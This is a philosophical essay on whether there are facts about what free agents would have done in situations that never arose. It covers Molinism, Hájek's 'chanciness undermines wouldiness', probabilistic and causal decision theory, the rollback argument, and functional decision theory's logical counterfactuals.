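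Merricks could deny this. He thinks the world has a "subjunctive aspect", which for a Molinist includes what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. This view is consistent, and the grounding objection can't refute someone who accepts it. But the Molinist is then adding a kind of fact that no observer in Boston could detect, and it seems fair to ask for a better reason to add it than that we sometimes talk as if it existed.

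### "Would" and "might"

A second argument for the same conclusion starts from the meaning of the words. Lewis held that "would" and "might" are *duals*, meaning that "if C were the case, A would be the case" is equivalent to denying "if C were the case, A might not be the case". This follows from his picture of closest worlds if "would" is about all of them and "might" is about at least one. For Curley, the argument goes:

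1. If Smedes had offered $20,000, Curley might have refused.
2. If Curley might have refused, then it is false that he would have accepted.
3. So it is false that he would have accepted.

Swapping "accepted" and "refused" gives the conclusion that it is also false that he would have refused.

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek defends the second step without relying on Lewis's theory. He needs only the claim that the two statements can't both be true. "He might have refused, and he would have accepted" sounds contradictory. Hájek explains that "might" leaves refusal possible and "would" rules it out. He also notes that people ordinarily dispute a claim about what would have happened by pointing out what might have happened. And a speaker who says that Curley might have refused adds nothing by continuing, "furthermore, it's not true that he would have accepted".

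But a Molinist can explain all of this by reading "Curley might have refused" as "for all we know, Curley would have refused". It would then be odd to assert that he would have accepted while admitting that, for all we know, he wouldn't have, because we would be claiming to know something and admitting that we don't. There could still be a fact about what he would have done. Keith DeRose and Sarah Moss both hold that we can't properly assert the two statements together, even though both may be true.

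Schwarz, in *Might counterfactuals*, argues against this reading using the example of an indeterministic coin that nobody tosses. He judges that the coin might have landed heads if tossed, but that it is false that it would have. If both judgments are correct, "might" can't mean "for all we know, it would have", because we know it is false that it would have. Schwarz admits that these judgments are controversial, and Molinists will reject the second.

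Hájek avoids the question of what anyone knows by appealing to chance. If there would have been some chance that Curley would refuse, then he might have refused, however much we know. This makes the first step of the argument much harder to reject, and it makes the argument apply to far more than free choices.

### Whether most ordinary counterfactuals are false

The butcher would have had a tiny chance of refusing to sell the ground beef, so by the same reasoning it is false that he would have sold it. The argument also applies when no one is making a choice. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that someone who jumps will not come down, because all of his particles could "tunnel" to somewhere far away. Hájek therefore thinks that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, as are most of the counterfactuals people utter. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness".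 He doesn't think determinism would make these counterfactuals true, because "if I were to jump" doesn't specify exactly how he jumps, and a few of the possible ways would end bizarrely.

Many people will see this as a reason to reject the standard that led to it. The obvious alternative is that a very high chance is enough for "would". *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (Leitgeb 2012) develops such a view, on which a counterfactual is true or approximately true when the chance of the outcome, given the situation, is very high.

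Hájek's objection to setting a threshold uses a biased coin with a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. Suppose this is high enough for "would", and imagine tossing the coin 100 million times. Each toss, taken individually, would land heads, so presumably all of them would, and the coin would never land tails. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of getting none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the same standard also implies that there would be at least one tail. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can always imagine a more biased coin and more tosses. Saying "approximately true" instead of "true" is less vulnerable to this objection, since many small errors can add up to a large one.

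Another reply is that strange outcomes happen only in distant worlds. Lewis suggested that remarkable coincidences, which he called *quasi-miracles*, make a world less similar to ours even when they break no laws. Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on what surprises people, and that a world with billions of long runs of coin tosses and not one remarkable run would be very remarkable. He also imagines an untossed coin connected to a Doomsday machine that would destroy the world if the coin landed tails. A world where the coin lands heads and life goes on is surely more like ours than one where everything is destroyed, but this is no reason to think that the coin would have landed heads. Adams found the same problem in the case of Saul.

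A third group of philosophers holds that the standard for "would" depends on context. In most conversations, we can properly ignore the possibility of tunneling, so "I would come down" is true. Once someone mentions quantum mechanics, the standard rises. Hájek objects that the chance doesn't go away when people stop thinking about it. Contextualists can accept this, because their claim is about what the sentence means in a given conversation. Contextualism is probably the best option for someone who agrees with Adams about Curley and still wants to say that a jumper would come down. We can ignore the chance that the butcher would refuse, but not the chance that Curley would refuse $20,000, because Smedes is asking about that possibility.

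Hájek accepts the result and tries to make it less shocking. He thinks "I would come down" is false but perfectly good to assert, because it is true that there would be an overwhelming chance of coming down. On his view, though, the claims in Curley's case and the butcher's are both false, and the cases differ only in how large the chances are.

### Unsettled but not false

Kocurek argues in *Does Chance Undermine Would?* that the two principles Hájek needs cause trouble even for people who don't mind his conclusion. The first is that if there would be some chance of an outcome, it could happen. The second is that "it would happen" and "it could fail to happen" can't both be true.

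It seems possible for Curley to take the $20,000 even though there is some chance that he won't, since something similar is true whenever a chancy event happens. If that situation came about, Curley would take the money, since his taking it is part of the situation. But the chance of his not taking it is also part of the situation, so he could fail to take it. By Hájek's principles, these can't both be true, so the situation is impossible after all. To accept this, we would have to say that nothing ever happens while there is a chance that it won't. Worse, Kocurek shows that, with some modest further assumptions, it could never be true that a coin would have some chance of landing heads and some chance of landing tails.

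Kocurek's solution is to distinguish what is true from what is *settled*, meaning that it has a chance of 1. If Curley would have had some chance of refusing, then it is not settled that he would have accepted, but it may still be true. Kocurek also works out a different escape on Hájek's behalf, which takes "he would accept" to mean "he would accept with chance 1". But Kocurek thinks this fits badly with how we combine counterfactuals with chances and degrees of belief. For instance, people readily say that there is a 50% chance that the coin would have landed heads, which is a strange thing to say about a statement they know to be false.

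If Kocurek is right, the argument from "might" is weaker than it seemed, because Curley's chance of refusing doesn't make it false that he would have accepted. A critic of Molinism who wants to show that this is false has to rely on the grounding objection instead.

### Three versions of "no fact"

The claim that there is no fact about Curley can mean several things. Hájek discusses a story of Stalnaker's in which Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about a fair coin that somebody stole before they could toss it. Tweedledee is convinced that it would have landed heads, and Tweedledum that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker says we have little inclination to think that one of them must be right. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong. Their claims might instead have no truth value, or it might be indeterminate which of them is right, as it is with Verdi and Bizet on Stalnaker's theory of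 conditionals.

We can see the difference by imagining bets on Curley. One ticket pays $10 if he would have accepted the $20,000, and the other pays $10 if he would have refused. If both counterfactuals are false, both tickets lose. If neither has a truth value, neither ticket wins or loses, and it is natural to refund them. If it is indeterminate which one is true, a person holding both tickets can reasonably demand $10, because it is true that Curley would have either accepted or refused. But if two people hold one ticket each, nothing determines which of them to pay, and no further investigation of Curley would help.

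The versions also differ over how Curley can answer an accuser who says "you would have done it for $20,000". If both counterfactuals are false, Curley can truthfully deny the accusation, but he can't truthfully add that he would have refused. If they have no truth value, he can't call the accusation false, but he can object that it doesn't state a fact. If the matter is indeterminate, neither the accusation nor his denial is definitely true.

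Adams answers people who blame God for not creating free creatures who would always have done right. He denies that there is any truth that God would have had such creatures if he had acted differently, so God can't be at fault for ignoring it. This reply requires only that the counterfactual is not true, so any of the three versions would support it. But Adams also finds it very plausible that God would *probably* have had better-behaved creatures, on the whole, if he had acted differently, so the critics still have a complaint.

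The choice of version hardly matters to someone making plans. "Curley would take it" is not definitely true on any version, so Smedes should also prepare for a refusal. Knowing what would probably happen at Keilah was enough for David.

Hájek has an argument for preferring falsity to indeterminacy. It sounds wrong to say "the coin might have landed tails, and it is indeterminate whether it would have landed heads". If it is definitely true that the coin might have landed tails, and this rules out that it would have landed heads, then the second claim is simply false. A defender of indeterminacy can answer that "might have landed tails" only means that it is not definitely true that the coin wouldn't have. On that reading, the two halves of the sentence are compatible. The indeterminacy version also keeps the truism that Curley either would have taken the money or wouldn't have, which is some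 reason to prefer it. (All three versions concern open cases only. *Counterfactual nonrealism* is more sweeping, since it denies any fact about what would have happened had someone acted differently.)

### The comparison with the open future

A parallel dispute concerns statements such as "Curley will take the money tomorrow", when nothing yet settles whether he will. Here, too, one can say that "he will" and "he won't" are both false today, that neither has a truth value yet, or that one is true although it isn't settled which. Adams notes that most philosophers, including Suárez but not Molina, have thought that such a prediction can be true by corresponding to what eventually happens.

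Kocurek uses the comparison against Hájek, who claims that anyone who believes in a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed has misunderstood chance. One could just as well say the same of anyone who believes in a fact about how a coin *will* land, and Hájek doesn't seem to believe that. Hájek answers that there is eventually a "moment of reckoning" for predictions, but never for counterfactuals about chancy events. Kocurek grants this difference but doubts that it explains why denying Hájek's principle would be a misunderstanding of chance.

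Both of them seem to be right. Chance can't rule out a fact about Curley, because tomorrow's toss is just as chancy and there may still be a true prediction about it. But the toss, unlike the offer to Curley, will take place. The case against a fact about Curley therefore depends on the absence of anything to make it true, and someone can accept that case while believing that there are already truths about tomorrow. Someone who doubts even those truths has even more reason to doubt that there is one about the $20,000. If Smedes were planning to offer the money tomorrow, he could wait and see what Curley did, but he never made the offer, so there will be no response to observe.

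## The view that only probabilities can be given

Smedes can't observe a response to an offer he never made, but he might still work out how likely Curley was to take the money, just as Adams allowed that Saul would probably have besieged Keilah. The middle view holds that, for open choices, there is a fact about how likely the agent would be to accept but none about whether the agent would accept. Suppose that Curley likes money, is a little vain, and would have had a 0.7 chance of accepting $20,000. On the middle view, nobody could have told Smedes more than that probability, however well they knew Curley.

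"Chance" here means an objective feature of the situation, not a measure of somebody's ignorance. If a client is 70% confident that his accountant would tell him to sell the house, the 70% measures only his confidence. The chance that she would say this is either 0 or 1, because her training already determines her advice.

The grounding objection does not rule out "If Smedes had offered $20,000, Curley's chance of accepting would have been 0.7", although this is also a counterfactual, because there is something to make it true. Cohen and Timmerman (2023) point out in *Probabilism* that even laws of nature that leave the future open can, together with the present state of the world, entail how probable an act is. Two Bostons alike in everything that exists or happens would then also be alike in Curley's chances, whereas according to the Molinist they could still differ in what he would have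 done.

### How confident to be that he would have accepted

All the views so far are compatible with the probability of 0.7. They differ over what else we can assert and how confident we should be that Curley would have accepted.

| Position | What we can assert | Confidence in "he would have accepted" |
|---|---|---|
| There is always a fact | Either "he would have accepted" or "he would have refused" is true, but we don't know which | 0.7 |
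| No fact, because both statements are false | The chance would have been 0.7, but it is false that he would have accepted | 0 |
| No fact, because it is indeterminate which is true | The chance would have been 0.7, and he would have either accepted or refused | None that it is definitely true |
| Skyrms's thesis | The chance would have been 0.7 | 0.7 |

The Molinist's confidence is 0.7 because someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better evidence about it, should have confidence equal to that chance. People who take the present position have no confidence at all in something with a 0.7 chance, which sounds strange. But they are fully confident about the chance itself, and if Smedes were about to make the offer, they would bet on Curley's response just as the Molinist would.

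Brian Skyrms found a way to keep the more natural number. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Skyrms equated the probability of a counterfactual with the chance we should expect the outcome to have, given the act and whatever lies outside the agent's influence. Suppose Smedes thinks Curley is equally likely to have gambling debts or not, and that Curley's chance of accepting is 0.9 if he has them and 0.5 if he doesn't. Smedes should then be ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7 confident that Curley would accept, even though he is sure that the chance itself isn't 0.7. This fits the way people talk about untossed coins. But the 0.7 is Smedes's estimate of a chance, not the probability that some further fact about Curley holds.

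### How much causal decision theories assume

Gallow sorts the founders of causal decision theory by how much they take to be determinate about what would result from each option, which for Smedes includes Curley's response. Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assumed that each option always has a definite outcome that would result from it. Their rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

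U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

where A is the option, O runs through the possible outcomes, V(O) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(A □→ O) is the agent's probability that O would result if the agent did A.

Gallow uses a bad bet to show what goes wrong if there are no definite outcomes. For $100, you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so you would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land, so it is false that you would lose $99 and false that you would lose $100. Both statements then have probability 0, so the losses weighted by these probabilities add up to 0, and buying the ticket looks no worse than keeping your money. Conditional excluded middle isn't enough to fix this, because on Stalnaker's supervaluation account neither statement is true by itself, so each still has probability 0.

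Lewis denied that each option has a definite outcome, and he and Skyrms assumed only that each option has definite chances of leading to the various outcomes. Suppose Smedes assigns a value of 10 to an acceptance, 0 to making no offer, and −30 to a refusal, after which Curley would go to the newspapers. With a 0.7 chance of acceptance, making the offer is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2, so Smedes should not make it, even though Curley would probably accept. Gibbard and Harper's rule also gives −2 if there is a fact about what Curley would do and Smedes is 0.7 confident that he would accept. So once Smedes knows the chance of acceptance, a further fact that he doesn't know makes no difference to his planning.

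Lewis had misgivings about assuming even this much, since he recognised it as a special case of conditional excluded middle, applied to statements about chances. If Smedes might have made the offer tactfully, with a 0.8 chance of success, or bluntly, with a 0.6 chance, perhaps there is no single chance that the offer would have had. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce therefore allow for indeterminate chances too. The difficulty seems less serious for chances than for outcomes, because specifying how Smedes makes the offer may leave only one chance. But if Curley's choice is open, no description of the offer will break the tie between the worlds where he accepts and the worlds where he refuses.

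### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether Professor Procrastinate should agree when an editor asks him to write a review. The best outcome, worth 10, is that he agrees and writes it. The worst, worth −10, is that he agrees and never writes it. Declining is worth 0. He is able to write the review, but in the usual version of the story, he wouldn't write it if he agreed.

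*Actualists* think that whether the professor should agree to write the review depends on what he would do. Agreeing would lead to −10, so he should decline. *Possibilists* think it depends on what he could do. The best he can do is agree and then write the review, and agreeing is part of that, so he should agree. Many actualists add that he is obliged to do only what he could secure by forming an intention now. They too would want him to agree if resolving today to write the review would get it written. The case is harder if his resolutions make no difference.

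Cohen and Timmerman think both positions have something right and something badly wrong. If the professor follows the possibilists' advice, he is certain to bring about the worst of the three outcomes. Actualists avoid this, but they excuse him from doing a good thing he can do just because he is disposed not to do it.

Both sides assume a counterfactual of freedom, that if the professor agreed, he would freely fail to write the review. Cohen and Timmerman deny that there are any such truths. They argue that a free act settles a question that nothing had settled before. If it is already true that he wouldn't write the review after agreeing, then his failure to write it is settled once he agrees, and so isn't free. A Molinist can reply, as Craig does, that the professor still has the power to write it. Cohen and Timmerman also think that every prediction of a free act is false until the act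 takes place, but their proposal doesn't need this. A truth that depends on whether the professor eventually writes the review can't help him decide whether to agree.

Their proposal is to replace the missing fact with a probability. If *p* is the chance that he would write the review after agreeing, then agreeing is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than 0.5. With a chance of 0.7, agreeing is worth 4 and he should agree. With a chance of 0.4 it is worth −2 and he should decline. His chance of agreeing in the first place doesn't enter the calculation, so the proposal doesn't require him to assign probabilities to the options he is choosing between.

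The proposal also takes account of the stakes. In Cohen and Timmerman's example, a doctor, Stella, has a patient who needs two injections. If she gives the first, she has only a 0.1 chance of giving the second. Suppose that giving both is worth 10, giving neither is worth 0, and giving only the first kills the patient, which is worth −10,000. Starting the treatment is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999, so she should not start. But if the patient will otherwise die tomorrow, giving neither is worth −9,999, and she should start. The actualist and the possibilist each give the same advice in both cases, although the sensible choice differs.

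The proposal still faces a milder form of the complaint against actualism. It implies that a professor whose laziness lowers his chance of writing a review to 0.1 should decline, even though he could agree and write it. Cohen and Timmerman point out that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. That excuses a professor who is unable to write the review, but one with a 0.1 chance of writing it is able to. Someone who rejects laziness as an excuse when the professor certainly wouldn't write the review is unlikely to accept it when he probably wouldn't.

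### Imagining that the professor agrees

Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* raises a different problem. Suppose the professor knows his own habits and sensibly decides to decline. To find out how good agreeing would have been, we have to imagine that he agrees. In that imagined case, does he still have the beliefs and desires that actually made him decline?

If we let the professor's attitudes change so that agreeing to write the review makes sense, then presumably he agrees because he expects to finish it, and the natural explanation is that he cares more about his duties than he actually does. A professor like that may well write the review, so it looks as though the actual professor should have agreed, which is wrong. This approach also implies that whatever people chose, they would be choosing sensibly by their own standards, but surely people can sometimes choose badly.

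If we keep his beliefs and desires fixed, he agrees despite having every reason not to, as if something had gone wrong in his brain. Schwarz gives the example of someone who is afraid of heights and stays away from a cliff edge. If she walked towards the edge still just as afraid, she would presumably turn round at once and see a doctor. That isn't what we want to know when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge. Schwarz adds that allowing some chance of each only combines the two problems.

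How we imagine the professor agreeing can reverse the proposal's advice. His chance of writing might be 0.8 if we imagine him with a stronger sense of duty and 0.1 if we imagine him agreeing by a slip, and under the proposal he should agree in the first case and decline in the second. In a comment on the post, Gallow suggests that when we imagine a choice, we assume that the agent's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change and that the agent chooses for reasons that still apply afterwards. Schwarz asks what happens if the walker had no reason at all to go to the cliff. She must then either notice that she is doing something bizarre or be oddly unable to notice it.

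This problem largely doesn't arise in the Smedes case. To imagine Smedes making the offer, we have to change something about him, but we can leave Curley's motives as they were and ask how likely Curley would be to accept, given those motives. The problem is harder when we have to imagine the agent's own choice.

### Replaying the choice

So far we have assumed that Curley's chance is 0.7. We can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but Curley would have faced the $20,000 offer only once. Peter van Inwagen's *replay argument*, usually called the rollback argument, seems to show how even a single choice could have a chance, though he meant it to show that an undetermined choice can't be free.

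Alice is deciding whether to lie, nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before she chose, lets events run forward again, and repeats this a thousand times. In the version that Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, gives, Alice has told the truth 68 times after 100 runs and 699 times after 1,000. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

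1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of runs in which she tells the truth will almost certainly settle down to a definite number.
2. If it does, that number is her chance of telling the truth in every run, including the original one.
3. An act that has a definite chance beforehand is not free.
4. So Alice did not act freely.

The middle view accepts the 0.7 from the opening steps, but Buchak sees no reason to think that the proportion would settle at any value. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, which applies only to trials that already have a fixed chance of success. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Nothing in the story makes such a series unlikely unless we assume that Alice has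 a chance of lying, which is what the story was supposed to prove.

Curley's chance of accepting couldn't come from replays. If "his chance is 0.7" meant that he would accept in about 70% of replays, it would depend on facts about what he would do in situations that never arise, and the middle view denies that there are such facts. Van Inwagen says only what would *probably* have happened in the replays. The chance must therefore be a *propensity*, a tendency that Curley has even if he chooses only once or never.

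Schlosser's *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism* gives a better account of where a propensity might come from. If Alice can act rationally, her reasons must influence her choice, though they don't determine it, and stronger reasons must tend to influence it more. Schlosser finds it hard to see how reasons could influence her except by making one choice objectively more probable than the other. On this account, Curley's chance of accepting a small bribe comes from how strongly money attracts him compared with how much the bribe's size offends him. Schlosser doesn't think this chance has to be an exact number. It may only be "about 0.7", or higher than the chance of a refusal.

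### Whether a chance makes the choice luck

If Curley does have a chance of accepting, van Inwagen's argument threatens his freedom. Van Inwagen thinks someone who had watched 726 replays couldn't resist the impression that the next one was a matter of chance. He concludes that the original choice was a matter of chance too, since it was no different. Shabo makes a similar charge in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* against *libertarians*, who believe we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. He argues that they can't plausibly distinguish free actions from the results of an overt randomiser.

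Some libertarians accept the element of luck and think it harmless. In *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) illustrate this position with a tiny die in Alice's brain. On this view, her decision is still her own as long as her beliefs and desires throw the die in the right way.

Others want Alice to have more control than that. Timothy O'Connor thinks that the agent herself, and not just some event in her brain, settles what she does. He says that a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the pub wouldn't guarantee anything about what he will do. It would only predict the pattern over many similar occasions. Bernáth and Tőzsér object that if Alice settles what happens in each run, she also settles the proportion of lies in the whole sequence, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. Derk Pereboom's related objection, discussed in *A New Role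 for Rollbacks*, is that if agents were free to settle each choice as they liked, it would be an incredible coincidence for the totals to match the probabilities so closely. These objections seem strong against O'Connor, but they don't affect libertarians who are content with the die.

*A New Role for Rollbacks* adds an argument meant to cover them too. If Curley has a 0.7 chance of accepting in each of 1,000 replays, the chance that he accepts in fewer than 600 is well below one in a billion. He has practically no ability to produce a very different pattern, and the paper concludes that his ability to choose otherwise on a single occasion isn't enough for free will either. This conclusion is doubtful, because pollsters can sometimes be almost certain of the rough result of a large election even though any individual voter can still vote the other way.

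Hartman argues that the Molinist's extra facts about what Alice would do don't remove the appearance of luck. If it is true that Alice would tell the truth in exactly these circumstances, then she tells the truth in every replay and nothing looks random. Hartman therefore changes the example so that the circumstances differ in ways that couldn't affect her, such as a speck of dust swerving before the Big Bang. Each version has its own counterfactual, and in some versions it could be true that she would lie. Someone watching all the versions would then see a mixture of truths and lies again.

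Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argue in *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025) that a choice can be both undetermined and under the agent's control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary, replies that indeterminism can't make a choice any more up to the agent. Smedes can ignore this dispute if he only wants a forecast, since a 0.7 chance is just as useful to him if Curley's choice is partly luck. It matters more to Cohen and Timmerman, who think that obligations require freedom and that free acts can have chances.

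### Choices without probabilities

Buchak suggests that people who find chance incompatible with freedom could deny that free acts have chances at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a similar possibility in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*. People often argue that an act must be either determined or random, and that it isn't free in either case. Aaronson replies that an act could be neither, because "random" means that there is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Computer scientists regularly study processes that could go in several ways without assuming such a distribution. For example, they analyse an algorithm without knowing its inputs or assigning probabilities to them. Aaronson thinks free choices might be like this.

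A student objected that you could find the probabilities by running a simulation many times and seeing what the person chose. Aaronson asked in reply what happens if, as in real life, we can't repeat the trial. By itself, that limit shows only that we couldn't measure the chance, and Curley might still have one. Buchak's replays support the stronger claim that even unlimited trials might not produce a probability.

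It isn't clear that physics rules out the possibility that a decision has no probability at all. Buchak cites Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result *if* someone makes a certain measurement, but no probability that anyone will decide to make it. However, if a decision is just a collection of the microscopic events that physicists study, it is hard to see why those events would have probabilities and the decision would not. Schlosser's argument also applies here, since anyone who thinks that Curley's accepting has no probability, not even a rough one, has to explain how his greed could make any difference to what he does.

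Smedes could still have a degree of belief about whether Curley would accept, perhaps from what he knows of other mayors, but there would be no objective chance for it to match. Joyce's version of causal decision theory gives some guidance when the chance may be missing. As Gallow reports it, the probability that Curley would accept must be at least the chance of acceptance that Smedes expects, and at most 1 minus the chance of refusal that he expects. Suppose Smedes is 80% confident that Curley's chance of accepting is 0.7, and 20% confident that Curley has no definite chance. The lower limit is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. Given the values Smedes put on the outcomes, the offer is worth making only if the probability is above 0.75, so the range doesn't quite settle whether he should make it. If the professor had the same range for the probability that he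 would write his review, he could agree to write it, because the whole range is above 0.5.

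## The view that the agent's decision procedure settles the answer

If Curley follows a fixed procedure, as the accountant does, Smedes's question has an answer. Calling Curley undecided about $20,000 then means only that he hasn't applied the procedure to that sum. The difficulty about his case came from assuming that nothing settled his choice in advance.

As a toy version, imagine that Curley runs the following program, and that he can only ever receive offers of $35,000 or $20,000:

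```
divide the offer by 7 and keep the remainder
if the remainder is even (0 counts as even), accept
if the remainder is odd, refuse
```

Smedes offers $35,000, which is exactly 7 × 5,000, so the remainder is 0 and Curley accepts. Nobody ever runs the program on 20,000, but 20,000 is 7 × 2,857 + 1, so the remainder would be 1 and Curley would refuse. This is an absurd way to decide whether to take a bribe, but a program that weighed the money against the risk of prison would also determine the answer for offers it was never run on.

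Topper (2020) writes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a deterministic decision algorithm will return the same output if it receives the same problem at another time or place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. They conclude that, by logical necessity, the same decision function returns the same output for the same input in every possible world.

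This gives the critics of Molinism the ground they asked for. Two Bostons in which Curley runs the same program can't differ in what it returns for $20,000, because they can't differ in the remainder. But this reply works only if Curley's deliberation is a computation, and it doesn't help if his choice is open in Adams's sense. Topper argues that a good decision process should be deterministic however the world works, but this is a claim about how people ought to decide, and Curley may not decide that way.

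### Running the program on a situation that never arose

In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018), Ibeling and Icard build a general theory of counterfactuals on this idea. To evaluate "if C were the case, A would be the case", we run a program while holding C fixed, ignoring any step that would change it, and check whether A holds when the program stops. A deterministic program can end in at most one way, so conditional excluded middle follows. Running the program gives us a single outcome, so we don't have to assume, as Stalnaker did, a function that selects a single world.

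However, some programs never stop. Ibeling and Icard count the counterfactual as true if A holds at the end of every run that ends. If no run ends, "Curley would accept" and "Curley would refuse" are both true by default, although it seems more natural to say that a man who would agonise forever would do neither. So exactly one of the two is true only if the program is certain to stop. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program would stop with a given result. If Curley's program stops, we can find the answer by running it, but until it stops we may have no way of telling whether it will.

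*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the approach to programs that make random choices by assigning probabilities to counterfactuals. If Curley's program drew a random number and accepted the bribe with probability 0.7, running it would give the same 0.7 as the middle view. The procedure would settle his chance of accepting, but not whether he would accept.

### Questions that are not complete inputs

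A program returns an output only for a complete input. "20,000" is a complete input for the toy program, but "a bribe" is not, since the program accepts one of the two possible bribes and refuses the other. So the question of whether Curley would take a bribe has no answer until somebody specifies the amount.

Real agents take in much more than a number. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the input as the agent's whole history of observations, and Topper's input covers everything relevant to the problem, including any information about other players. An offer of $20,000 fits a great many such histories. Smedes might have made it by telephone, over lunch, or with a reporter in the room. If Curley's procedure returns a refusal for all of them, we can say that he would have refused. If it returns a refusal for some and an acceptance for others, we can only list its answer for each history. We could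 weight the histories and calculate a probability, but this would not be a chance, because it would measure only how loosely Smedes had described the offer.

The natural remedy is to change only the offer and keep everything else as it was, but then we have to decide what "everything else" includes, as we did with closest worlds. *Decision theory*, an essay on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal networks, runs into the same problem. Pearl represents the world as a set of variables, each of which depends on some of the others. To work out whether more people would have gone to the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we leave the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season's usual influence on the weather, and recalculate the number of beach-goers. These steps are mechanical, but somebody must first turn the English sentence into a list of variables to change,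 and *Decision theory* acknowledges that it skips over this step.

Filling in the details can also change the answer in a way that Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories rule out. On their theories, if A would bring about both B and C, then A and B together would bring about C. Ibeling and Icard give an example where this fails. Alf's neighbors Bea and Cam would each like to help him if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. If Alf got into trouble, each would look, see nobody helping, and set off without checking again, so both would go. But if Alf got into trouble and Bea were already on her way, Cam would see her and stay home. Bea goes in both cases, but holding this fixed from the start interrupts the steps that would have led Cam to go.

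We can avoid the problem by saying when Bea is on her way. Ibeling and Icard think it is too strict to require this every time, partly because we often don't know how a program works inside. They mention image generators that might draw both clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. For the same reason, even if Smedes knows that an offer would make Curley hesitate and then accept, he can't infer that Curley would accept an offer that arrived when Curley was already hesitating.

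### Procedures that change

Experience changes most agents. Suppose that whenever Curley takes a bribe, his program adds 2 to the number it divides by. Before he takes the $35,000, it divides by 7 and he would refuse $20,000. Afterwards, it divides by 9, which leaves an even remainder of 2, so he would accept $20,000. Both answers are correct, but they are about different versions of Curley. Smedes wants to know whether he overpaid, so he needs the answer about the earlier version, while a contractor planning the next bribe needs the answer about the later one.

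A date is enough to identify the relevant version of an agent's decision procedure if that version exists now or existed in the past. It isn't enough when a woman of twenty wonders whether she would give up her house at sixty-five, because the procedure she will have at that age doesn't exist yet. Running her present procedure on a description of her life at sixty-five would show only what someone with a twenty-year-old's outlook would do in that situation.

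Alternatively, an agent's procedure can include the rules by which the agent changes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to describe agents as choosing a *policy*, a function that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent could have. A policy doesn't change when the agent learns something, because it already specifies what the agent would do after learning it. The bribe-taking Curley, for example, has the same policy throughout, which is to refuse $20,000 if it is the first offer and accept it if it follows an offer of $35,000. We then no longer have to ask which version of the woman's procedure is meant, but the complete input to it is now forty-five years of experience, which her question doesn't specify.

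### Supposing an output that the code does not give

So far, we have asked what a procedure would return for an input it never receives. An agent that is making up its mind has to ask what would happen if it took each of its options, including the ones it won't take. In Topper's notation, the agent's decision function *f* returns *b* for the situation *x*, but to assess another option *c*, the agent must ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*. This question is about the results of an act, but it matters here because any sensible procedure for responding to a bribe would compare the results of taking it and refusing it.

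In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what it could mean for a deterministic procedure to do something it doesn't do. Conditional probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes an option, are undefined if the agent is certain it won't take that option. Giving the option a tiny probability doesn't help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had hit it. Given that it takes this action, the agent should conclude that it is damaged and be willing to pay a large sum to be reset, so the action looks bad. The same problem arose when we imagined Professor Procrastinate agreeing by a slip.

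Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory, illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that has read its own source code, "A". The robot takes action X while feeling that it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. This raises the question of what it would have meant for the robot to take Y.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) sets out a similar dilemma about physical events. In a deterministic world, an event could have gone differently only if something had broken the laws of nature or the background conditions had been different. In the robot's case, the laws are those of logic and the background condition is its code. We can therefore suppose that the same code returns Y, suppose that the robot had different code, or deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Taylor considers all three and prefers to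 change the code.

*Logical counterfactuals* suppose that the agent's code stays the same but produces a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares need them because their theory tells an agent to choose whichever output of its decision function would have the best results, although only one output is logically possible. They say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning. But they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

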